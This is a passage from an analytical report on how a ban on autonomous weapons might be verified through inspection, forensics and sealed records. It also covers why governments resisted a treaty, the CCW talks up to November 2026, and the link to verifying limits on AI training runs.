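In the fifth step, the inspector moves from the drone to the control station, because Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to trace instructions to a human source. An inspection of the drone alone could miss a program at the base that sends valid commands, which the drone would obey.

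Suppose instead that the "fire" command passes through the drone's main computer, which the state keeps closed, and that nothing further along checks a code. The inspector cannot clear this drone, even if the main computer only relays the message. Many weapons in service might fail for this reason. Mittelsteadt conceded that current systems are highly interconnected and that states would probably have to introduce the zones gradually, as they built new weapons. As a precedent for such a long effort, Mittelsteadt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still destroying its stocks more than 20 years after joining. Sending every command through one checkpoint could also slow a weapon down, and opening part of its code could help hackers.

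For a large drone that carries missiles, the scheme answers the secrecy objection fairly well. Inspectors could not learn from it whether the operator had thought about the target, and with a centaur checkpoint the operator might be approving coordinates that a program had chosen. They would also miss a missile that picks its own target after launch, unless they examined the missile too.

Exploding drones are harder to verify. A drone that flies into a lorry and detonates on contact needs no separate order to fire, because steering into the lorry is the attack. To show that no program can select the lorry as a target, the state would have to let inspectors examine the flight controls and tracking software, which are much of what it wants to hide. It could put a checkpoint on the fuse so that the charge stayed inert until an operator armed it, but the armed drone could still turn towards a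 different target. Armies now use so many of these drones that this weakness matters more than it would have seemed to in 2021.

### Looking for an AI chip

States that refused to show any software could let inspectors examine the hardware instead. Mittelsteadt thought a firing subsystem with no AI chip and no connection to one was probably not under AI control. AI chips include graphics processors and custom-made circuits that do many simple multiplications at once, so they can recognise objects in video much faster than an ordinary processor can. Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey estimate that custom circuits would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years, and expected inspectors would soon be able to identify most AI systems by their chips.

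Mittelsteadt called this test "blunt" and suggested it only as a first pass. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and they may be enough for a small drone. Large and fast systems would be more likely to need special chips. Regulators might not be very concerned about a weapon too slow to be a real threat.

The small drones of 2025 and 2026 don't fit this description well. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a vision module for about $70, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The module keeps a drone locked on its target when the radio link fails, and in preliminary data from one brigade the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. A weapon that helps its pilot this much is a serious threat, whatever processor it uses, but it may comply with a ban on autonomous weapons because the pilot has already chosen the target when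 the link fails.

By contrast, razomua.media's *Drone Without a Pilot* describes an interceptor whose developers deliberately avoided AI models. They wrote a conventional vision program that detects an incoming drone, tracks it and flies to meet it. The program runs on cheap computers such as Nvidia's Jetson or the Orange Pi. Some Orange Pi boards have a small AI accelerator built into the main processor and others have none, so an inspector would have to identify the exact model. Even then, the presence or absence of an accelerator would not show whether the interceptor can find a target by itself, because its software does this without AI.

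AI chips have spread to weapons that people control. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Smart weapons* that it aims to equip every front-line drone with such capabilities. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) found Nvidia parts listed for both reconnaissance and attack drones in Ukraine's public database of components. When Ukrainian specialists identified a Jetson module in a new Russian cruise missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2026) wrote in *War&Sanctions* only that it "may indicate" the use of AI.

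An inspector who relied on chips would therefore suspect many drones that comply with the ban and might clear some that don't. Checking chips is probably still somewhat useful for large aircraft, where inspectors would have reason to ask about a powerful AI computer wired to the weapons.

### Keeping the approved program in place

Mittelsteadt proposed storing a hash of the approved code. Checking the weapon's code against that hash only during visits would miss a program swapped in between visits, but Mittelsteadt also imagined a "hashing device" on the weapon that would occasionally hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. Inspectors could hash only the code in the verification zone, so the state could update its navigation software without raising an alarm.

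The device would have to read the memory that the processor is actually using. If it relied on a copy of the code supplied by the weapon's computer, a cheating state could keep the approved version on board to supply on request and run a different one. In wartime, a broadcast can also give away a drone's position, and an enemy can jam it. The device could store the hashes and times instead, but inspectors would then get their warning late, or not at all if the drone was lost.

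Mittelsteadt also considered obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but people can't read it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled version and compare it directly with what they found later. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the best methods of the time took about a day to crack. Mittelsteadt judged them less secure than hashing.

### Listening to the processor

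A processor gives off faint radio waves, called Van Eck radiation, that vary with the instructions it executes. These could provide another way to detect software changes. With the owner's consent, inspectors would attach a sensor to an approved drone and record a "dictionary" of the patterns that its normal programs produce. An unfamiliar pattern would prompt a new inspection. The signals from a complex machine are too garbled to reveal its algorithms. Mittelsteadt saw this as an advantage because the sensor could detect a change without exposing the code.

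Mittelsteadt wrote that research funded by DARPA had detected injected malware more than 99% of the time, and inferred that the same process could expose forbidden changes to a weapon "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". In that research, *IDEA* (2019), Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recorded about 2,000 runs of three small programs on a simple circuit board, and infected 424 of them with malware. In a second test, they used an Arduino, a hobbyist's computer that runs at 16 megahertz, to control a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm. They attacked each device in 25 runs and detected every attack without a false alarm.

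These are impressive results for small programs. One of the changes Khan and colleagues caught added only two lines of code. But a hidden mode in a weapon would most resemble what they call code modification, and their first test included only 22 infected runs of that kind. To catch all of those runs in one of the three programs, they had to accept false alarms in up to 12% of normal runs.

Noise made detection much harder. Khan and colleagues scored their method by how often it ranked an infected run as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored over 99.5% when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, but only 67.4% when the signal was about three times as strong. They left large programs and multi-core processors to future work, and a modern drone is likely to have both.

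Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues addressed part of this in a follow-up, *REMOTE* (2019). They detected more than 99.9% of attacks, with fewer than 0.1% false alarms, across different copies of a device, over time and near other electronics. They also found that two earlier methods lost accuracy under such variation. These results are encouraging because Mittelsteadt had worried about ageing circuits and stray fields, but the test programs were still small, such as a pump controller.

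The bigger difference is that under a treaty, the owner of the weapon might be the one cheating. In the malware studies, the owner wants to catch an intruder and supplies a trustworthy sample of normal behaviour. A government could run the forbidden mode while inspectors recorded the dictionary, so that the sensor would treat it as normal, or run it later on a second, shielded computer. A dormant mode also gives off no pattern of its own until somebody uses it. The 99% figure shows that a sensor can notice small changes in a simple, known program, but it is little guide to how often inspectors would catch a government that had prepared for the sensor.

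### Judging by behaviour

All these methods require a state to let inspectors in and carry their equipment. Kallenborn's proposals of March 2025 require neither, because they rely on what outsiders can observe in combat and recover afterwards. They draw on *Sherlock Drone*, Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta's article on drone forensics. Kallenborn thought such evidence could deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons and encourage responsible norms, but did not expect it to stop all use.

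If a drone reacts to events much faster than a person could, a computer is probably making the decision. Suppose a lorry leaves cover and a drone turns towards it 0.3 seconds later, although the radio link alone would delay a human response by a second. No operator could have ordered that turn. But tracking software would react just as fast if an operator had locked the drone onto the lorry beforehand, so investigators would still need to find out whether a person had chosen the lorry. A state could also program a short delay into its weapons to make them appear to be under human control.

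Kallenborn also argued that people could hardly control hundreds of drones individually, so a very large attack suggests autonomy. The strength of this evidence depends on how many drones one person can control, and published figures vary widely. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025). *GURU* (2026) summarises DARPA field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly exceeded the threshold for overload. The Chinese state company CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). *PLA Watch 14* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes a test in which, according to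 Chinese state television, one person controlled more than 200.

For an attack by 200 drones, these ratios imply one, two, three or 200 operators. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. In their experiments, 34 volunteers watched short clips of up to 24 simulated drones and named the colour of one that vanished. Even in this simple task, accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight. Deciding whether to attack is much harder than identifying a missing drone, and an operator can supervise a swarm without approving each of its attacks.

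### A rough count for 200 drones

It is more useful to ask how much time a person had for each decision. The following calculation is only an illustration. Let *N* be the number of drones, *d* the time an operator needs to judge one target, and *T* the length of the attack. If the strikes are evenly spaced and each operator judges one target at a time, then

```
operators needed = N × d / T
```

For 200 drones, rounded up to whole people, this gives:

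| Time to judge one target | Strikes spread over ten minutes | Strikes within one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 | 17 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 20 | 200 |

An army that could assemble 117 operators for one operation could probably find 20, so an attack by 200 drones over ten minutes would prove very little. The evidence is stronger if investigators also know how many operators there were, perhaps from intercepted communications. If five people ran the attack and all 200 drones struck within a minute, each person had 1.5 seconds per drone, which is too little time for anyone to properly assess a new target.

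Counting operators is difficult. The DARPA-funded team in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) divided the work among a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, and field staff, so an eavesdropper who heard ten voices might be hearing only two or three operators.

Even 1.5 seconds per drone has innocent explanations. The planners might have chosen every target the day before and programmed each drone to fly to fixed coordinates. Kallenborn accepts that this would look much the same and would not trouble arms controllers. A pre-programmed drone needs no pilot in flight, and Zelenskyy, quoted in The Aviationist (2025), mentioned nearly 500 Russian attack drones in a single night. The operators might have locked the drones onto their targets one by one over the previous half hour. Or they might have approved a list of suggestions without reading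 it, which would be bad practice but would still leave a human in the loop.

Moving targets would help investigators separate these cases. A drone on a fixed route hits the place where a lorry was parked when the planners chose the target. If 200 drones pursue lorries that began to move after launch, and nobody detects a radio link, fixed routes can't explain the pursuit. Kallenborn suggests looking for this kind of adaptation. Investigators would need good video or radar tracks of the attack, which the side under attack is most likely to have.

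### What wreckage can show

Investigators can take apart drones that crash or fail to explode. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among the data they might recover. A log could show when the last command arrived and when the drone changed from manual to automatic steering. If a drone seems unable to receive commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

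Ukrainian investigators tried much of this after a Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia struck a wall and killed three people on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for the New York Times, reported that wreckage from this attack and others in the city had no antennas but contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson computers. According to Meduza's summary of the evidence, *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code that specified its targets, such as propane tanks.

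The missing antennas alone would not have been enough to show autonomy. As Kramer explains, some drones receive their pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable and others fly to coordinates entered before launch, so neither kind needs a radio. The code was much better evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need a program that identifies propane tanks.

Most of this evidence came from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but Meduza noted that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A treaty organization would want its own copy of the memory. Investigators could hash the contents in front of witnesses as soon as they recovered a drone, so that nobody could add a targeting program later without detection.

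It is also debatable whether the drone selected its own target. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and it chose a tank there. If the station was the target, a person had selected it and the drone only chose where to hit it, much as a missile may aim for a ship's engine room. If each tank was a separate target, the drone selected one by itself. A Ukrainian expert quoted by Kramer called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Good forensic work can establish how a drone behaves, but the treaty would have to specify whether that behaviour counts as autonomous.

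According to Ukrainian intelligence findings in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*, the recovered Russian V2U has a Jetson computer that can identify and attack targets without a person, but a pilot can also fly it over a mobile phone network. A working receiver therefore does not prove that a person was controlling the drone. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* adds that no other source had confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon.

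A log that shows no link at the moment of impact also proves little, because a person may have chosen the target before the link was lost. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which a Ukrainian drone locks onto its target and continues after losing the signal. Russia's Tyuvik drones also strike by themselves once operators have determined the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Investigators would have to find the lock in the log and work out whether a person or a program had made it. The control station may hold better evidence. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* advises analysts to examine the remote controller and any mobile device as well as the drone, but investigators of an enemy attack rarely have the controller or mobile device.

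A state that wanted to hide an autonomous mode could also destroy or encrypt the evidence. Kallenborn warns that military drones may have self-destruct devices and strong encryption. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that Ukrainian forces recovered one Russian drone with a targeting computer partly because its operator had forgotten to arm its self-destruct charge. Forensics would probably be harder under a ban, because states would have more reason to encrypt their drones' computers than Russia had in Zaporizhzhia, where its use of autonomous drones broke no treaty.

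Some uses of autonomous weapons become public only when somebody discloses them. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed in 2026 that ten autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. Kallenborn would also use evidence of this kind, including intercepted orders, training programmes and official statements. It may make a case convincing when a wreck alone raises only suspicion.

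### Using the methods together

The three approaches have different weaknesses, so a treaty would gain from combining them. Forensics could expose an illegal attack that left no sealed record, which is the largest gap in the sealed-record scheme. A sealed record could clear a state if its operators had approved each target in a mass attack that looked autonomous. Inspectors who had examined the firing subsystem in peacetime would know what to look for in the wreckage and could check a recovered program against the approved hash. Inspection and sealed records both work poorly for cheap exploding drones, so investigators would have to rely mainly on what they found on the ground.

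| | Subsystem inspection | Forensics and battlefield behaviour | Sealed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether anything except an operator can order the weapon to fire | Whether a recovered drone could attack by itself, and sometimes whether it probably did | That a person gave a command before a recorded attack |
| When | Before use, and again at later visits | After an attack, if somebody recovers a drone or records its behaviour | After an attack, when the treaty organization asks for the recording |
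| What the state must reveal | The design and code of the firing subsystem, and where its commands come from | Nothing by choice, although an enemy may learn a lot from the wreckage | Hash codes and times for every attack, and recordings of the attacks under inquiry |
| Whether it needs the state's cooperation | Yes | No, though control-station data would help | Yes |
| Main weaknesses | Software changes between visits, and drones that attack by steering into a target | Encryption, self-destruct devices and innocent explanations | Attacks without a record, and operators who approve everything |

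## Why governments adopted no verification scheme

In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised against a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it thought nobody could verify one. Congress had set up the commission as a temporary advisory body, so it did not make policy, but it gave probably the clearest official statement that a ban would be unverifiable. In the same report, it also suggested research into something very like Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records.

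### What the American commission concluded

The commission supported the existing US policy of opposing a ban. Its reasons appear in a chapter of its final report, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*:

1. States had not agreed on a definition, and a clear one might also restrict weapons that American forces already had.
2. States could not verify compliance. To show that a weapon was or was not autonomous, they would have to give foreign inspectors access to its code at short notice, and they would probably refuse because of the risk to their own security.
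3. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mainly restrict the United States and its allies. If allies joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

Gubrud and Altmann had given much the same reason in 2013 for not searching software, but they concluded that a treaty organization should check attacks instead. The commission opposed a ban, at least for now.

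The commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but it wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to work on changing that. It suggested that weapons produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could spot-check if someone suspected a violation. This is close to the 2013 scheme, although the chapter's notes do not cite Gubrud or Altmann. But the commission had a different purpose, which was to assure other countries that a weapon was working as intended, and a weapon designed to pick its own targets could pass that test. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter includes the assessment and the call for research but omits the suggestion about records, which was the only concrete one.

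Even a proven recording scheme might not have changed the commission's mind, because the commission disagreed with the rule that the records would check. In its view, once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps by itself while the person remains accountable. The commission thought that requiring explicit approval of every step was "neither realistic nor desirable", since commanders might turn to less precise weapons and cause more collateral damage. Gubrud and Altmann do not require approval of every step, but they do require an operator to select each target, so the operator could not authorise an attack on a group and leave the weapon to choose among its members.

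The commission also recommended that the United States declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to declare the same. It accepted that these promises "would not be verifiable" but thought they could still be stabilising, because a country that trusted its rivals not to automate their launch decisions would have less reason to automate its own.

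The same reasoning could support an unverified ban on autonomous weapons. The main difference seems to be that the nuclear promise matched existing American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons that the commission expected to be valuable. A better reason for treating the two differently is that a state probably gains little by secretly automating its nuclear launches, but could gain a lot by secretly building autonomous drones.

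The US AI commission wrote that a global ban was "not currently" in American or international interests, but it left open regulating particular technologies once states could verify an agreement about them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* slightly overstates this position by describing the commission as ruling out American adherence to any binding prohibition.

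Two years later, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) were more hopeful, and thought arms control might be feasible in some cases under the right conditions. They agreed that verification is challenging for any military capability based on software, but listed several possible methods. States could accept intrusive inspections, restrict computing hardware, or regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight, payload or autonomous behaviour. Limits on size or payload would be the easiest to check, but they would restrict remotely operated weapons as well as autonomous ones.

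### The State Department paper of 2020

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, had reached a harsher verdict than the commission a year earlier. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), he considered a proposal to create an international authority for weapons software, modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. Every state would give the authority the source code for all its weapons, and the authority's computer scientists would certify which weapons could kill autonomously.

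Ford called the whole idea "entirely unworkable". He raised the familiar objections about secrecy and about programs that change after an inspection, and doubted that the authority could protect the code from theft. He also said that a state could leave the software on the weapon alone and have an algorithm elsewhere respond to the weapon's requests for permission to shoot.

The remote algorithm is the most interesting of these objections because it would defeat any inspection limited to the drone. The 2013 scheme partly addresses it, since the camera at the console films the operator's hands and a state that used an algorithm would have to stage that video. Ford did not discuss records made during an attack, so the verdict applies only to certifying software in advance, which Gubrud and Altmann had already abandoned.

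Ford also had objections that even a perfect inspection system would not have answered. He doubted that anyone could define these weapons well enough to ban them, and thought careful legal reviews by each state were a better approach. He could imagine situations in which lethal autonomy would be appropriate, such as a tank battle in a desert or defence against ballistic missiles.

Ford also argued that a ban without verification would restrain scrupulous governments and leave the others free. His example was that the United States obeys the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no verification protocol. But he also noted that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty that has inspectors. If inspectors cannot stop a determined violator, adding them to a ban on autonomous weapons would presumably not have satisfied Ford either. Nitze's standard is less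 demanding because it only requires inspectors to reveal a significant violation in time for others to respond.

### Opponents who relied on existing law

Ford and the commission both spoke from within the American system, and other opponents of a treaty did not necessarily share their view of verification. Russia's best-known argument is legal. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) quotes a Russian working paper of March 2019, according to which concerns about these weapons "can be addressed through faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms". The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had taken a similar position in 2017, when they favoured national weapon reviews.

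A government that considers existing law sufficient has no need to call a ban unverifiable, because in its view there is no new rule to verify. This position also makes secrecy easier, because each state reviews its own weapons and decides how much to publish.

The American position was partly legal as well. According to Sauer, the United States wanted to keep exploring how autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, and submitted a working paper on the subject in 2019. Sauer gives India a more practical motive, which was that it saw a chance to close the technological gap with the most advanced armies. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, and the Indian government is not on record as saying it.

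### Was verification the real obstacle?

Governments might have considered a ban if somebody had shown them how to verify it. It is also possible that the main opponents rejected a ban because they wanted the weapons or thought existing law was sufficient, and that the difficulty of verification was at most a supporting argument.

Altmann wrote in 2024 that verifiability was not yet prominent in the debate, and found this striking because it had ranked high in earlier discussions of arms control. He added that governments had sometimes called a treaty unverifiable as a pretext, to avoid opposing arms control openly.

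Altmann's main example of how much verification can matter is the treaty banning nuclear tests. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and when the Senate rejected this one in 1999, verifiability was a major point of contention. The government then commissioned the National Academies to study the technical questions, and they published reports in 2002 and 2012, but by 2024 the United States had still not ratified the treaty. This shows that years of technical work may not be enough to win ratification, though it does not prove that the senators' doubts in 1999 were insincere.

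UNIDIR's records of the talks support Altmann's impression. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Anand and Puscas (2023) compared the proposals that states had submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts. They sorted these into 11 themes, chosen to cover the key elements of the proposals and of several years' discussion. The themes include legal reviews, risk mitigation and even the peaceful uses of AI, but not verification.

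Sauer attributed the deadlock to two other causes. The first was that autonomy is unusually hard to regulate, because it is not a type of weapon that inspectors can count. He therefore thought diplomats had been wrong to look for a definition of the weapon, and should instead agree on which decisions people must make. He also thought some delegations had complained about the missing definition to justify going slowly. If so, they used the missing definition the way Altmann says governments have used verification.

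The second cause is military value. Blinding lasers were what Sauer calls an "exotic niche capability", and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Autonomy offers advantages across many kinds of weapon:

- one person could operate dozens or hundreds of machines, perhaps as a swarm;
- a weapon would not need a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace;
- a weapon could react without waiting for a distant operator, which Sauer considers the main attraction.

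Governments were abandoning arms control agreements that had tested inspection systems, so they were unlikely to sign a new one with an untested verification scheme. When Sauer wrote, during what he called an "arms control winter", the INF Treaty had ended and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory, was in trouble. New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, has since expired.

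The two readings overlap, because the value of a weapon affects how much verification a government wants. A state that expects autonomous drones to decide battles will want much better evidence that its rivals have given them up. The commission's third objection also depends partly on verification, because Russian and Chinese promises would be less empty if other states had a good chance of catching a violation. Verification may therefore have mattered more to the commission than its listing as one of three reasons suggests.

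Still, the second reading seems closer to the truth. Ford and the commission both had objections that inspection could not have resolved, and the commission accepted an unverifiable promise when it required little. Russia's quoted argument was about law. If unverifiability had been the main obstacle, the opponents would probably also have made a serious effort to remove it. The commission recommended such an effort in 2021, but nobody appears to have published even a prototype of the sealed-record scheme since.

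Research on verification can still be useful. Altmann hoped that spreading word that verification is possible would help convince decision-makers. A working scheme could help persuade a government that leaned towards a treaty but worried about cheating. It would also test the sincerity of other governments, which could no longer reject a ban by saying that verification was impossible.

### What the supporters of a treaty asked for

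The main treaty proposals did not contain a detailed inspection system, so opponents never had to reject one in negotiations. In October 2020, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed elements for a treaty, including a general duty for states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on some weapons and rules for using others. The proposal also called for reporting, verification and cooperative measures to encourage compliance, but did not specify how verification would work.

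In July 2022, Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted a complete draft of a sixth CCW protocol, Protocol VI. As Anand and Puscas summarise it, the draft has seven articles, two of which deal with what happens after a state joins. Each state would act against violations committed by people or on territory under its control. Members would consult each other, meet every year, and report on their own compliance before each meeting. The convention's support staff would circulate the reports. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines has a similar arrangement.

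Four months earlier, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed principles and good practices. The document restates the existing law of war and adds voluntary standards for designing, developing and using these weapons. Each state would apply them through its own national system and could choose to share its policies and experience.

| | Human Rights Watch's elements | Draft Protocol VI | Voluntary principles |
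|---|---|---|---|
| New legal obligations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports by states | Required | Required every year | Optional |
| Action against violations | National laws and cooperation between members | Each state deals with violations under its control | Each state uses its existing national system |
| Regular meetings | Yes | Every year | No new ones |
| Outside verification | Called for, without details | None | None |

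The compliance articles of Protocol VI would work best against a soldier who disobeyed orders. If an officer switched a drone to a forbidden autonomous mode, the government could investigate and prosecute. But if the government had ordered the switch, it would have to report and punish its own violation. Other members could raise the matter at the annual meeting, but they would need evidence from elsewhere, such as wreckage or intercepted orders.

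Protocol VI's main verification advantage over the voluntary principles is that a false report would itself breach a legal duty. The reports could also become more useful over time if the members agreed on what to include. They might begin with a list of remotely operated weapons, for example, and later add the hash codes of attacks. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty organization goes much further than anything in the draft.

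The supporters probably had good tactical reasons to ask for so little. Under its mandate, the Group had to take the CCW's existing protocols into account, and none of those has a standing inspectorate. A demand for cameras in control rooms would have given opponents something new to attack before anyone had agreed on the rule the cameras were meant to help enforce. But because no delegation was asking for a verification scheme, researchers had little reason to refine one, and without one, officials like Ford could treat disclosing source code as the only option.

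### From the draft text to the decision of November 2026

At the end of 2022 the CCW's members told the Group to "intensify" its work on the proposals. A year later they gave it the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair presented a draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported using it for negotiations. In 2024 Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding treaty and ten against.

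On 5 September 2026 the Group agreed on a final text. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, nearly 130 countries accepted a definition of these weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the text for not fully reflecting the progress made in the sessions, but considered it a good enough foundation for negotiations.

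The CCW's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal on the table became weaker as the week went on:

- On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.
- Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported finishing within a year.
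- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark wording that is still in dispute. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
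- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The members therefore agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left its legal force open, so a later meeting could adopt it as a binding protocol, but only if nobody objected. JURIST attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold, Russia raised the last objections, but the United States had also helped weaken the text, in November and in the September report.

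In 2021 the American commission's first objection was that states had no agreed definition. By autumn 2026 they had agreed on one, at least loosely, but the conference still did not authorise treaty negotiations. This evidence is not decisive, because the definition may have been too vague to satisfy American officials. But it suggests that meeting a technical objection is not enough to produce a treaty, and solving verification may well not be enough either.

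The disputes over wording also suggest that verification was not what blocked agreement. Løvold describes arguments over whether to negotiate, what to call the result and whether it would add to existing law, but none over how to check compliance. The last stages took place in private, so some delegations may have raised verification there. Diplomats also tend to discuss inspections only after they have agreed on what would be inspected. Even so, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", although accepting it would not have committed Russia to admitting inspectors.

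In 2021 Sauer thought the CCW was unlikely to produce more than "soft law", such as a political declaration or a list of best practices, and so far that forecast looks right. A non-binding instrument could still invite states to keep sealed records voluntarily, which Altmann has suggested as a first step.

Løvold expects states that want binding rules to seek them outside the CCW, as campaigners did with landmines and cluster munitions. In those negotiations, no single government could veto a verification article, and the supporters could try out a full scheme. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out, so the members would mainly be checking each other, and the treaty organization would have no American or Russian drone records to inspect.

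## What carried over to agreements on general AI

During the Geneva talks, other researchers took up the similar problem of verifying limits on general-purpose AI, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. They worried that it might become dangerous enough for states to agree on limits, and each state would then want to check that the others were complying. Most of this work concerns training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

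Like Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, some of the resulting proposals use hashes to seal a digital record, which stays with its owner and is opened only for an inspection. But the citations suggest that most of these researchers did not get the ideas from Gubrud and Altmann.

### Who cited whom

The clearest link is Mittelsteadt's 2021 CSET report, which discusses AI arms control in general, although its main example is a drone. Mittelsteadt cites Gubrud's 2014 post twice, once for the view that inspecting military systems is too difficult to be worthwhile and once for the view that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software. Gubrud had raised these difficulties to propose sealed records as a way around them. Mittelsteadt repeated the difficulties but not that proposal, and suggested hashing a weapon's code instead of an operator's order. The objection seems to have been taken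 up more widely than Gubrud's solution, since the US AI commission also used it against a ban a month later.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a scheme for monitoring large training runs. (Chinchilla was an AI model from 2022.) Its 70 references include Mittelsteadt's report, the treaty elements that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2020, and a paper by Scharre and Lamberth on arms control for AI, but nothing by Gubrud or Altmann. The link to Mittelsteadt is weak, because Shavit cites the report only in a list of works on whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable. Shavit credits the technique to "proof of learning", a method published in 2021 that lets people prove they trained a particular model.

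Later papers on verifying general AI agreements have weaker links to the work on autonomous weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists 126 references, none by Gubrud, Altmann or Mittelsteadt. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) cites Shavit and Baker but none of those three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier treaties on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, but its account of related work names no research on autonomous weapons.

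Not drawing on the 2013 scheme may have been a missed opportunity. Baker found that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues" for checks centred on software or computer hardware. The scheme would have been a closer analogue, since it already dealt with how to check a secret digital file without taking it from its owner.

People also pass on ideas in conversation, which reference lists don't record. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented on both Mittelsteadt's report and Shavit's paper and co-wrote the 2025 report. Still, a shared background probably explains more of the resemblance. Hashes are a standard tool of computer security, and nuclear inspectors have long used seals, declarations and sampling. They also had ways to protect secrets. Under the New START treaty, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the design.

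### Sealing a training run

Shavit's scheme is the closest counterpart to the sealed engagement record. It works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the basic software built into it) briefly halts the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
2. The owner also keeps a "training transcript", which contains the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of it.
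3. Inspectors pick some of the owner's chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
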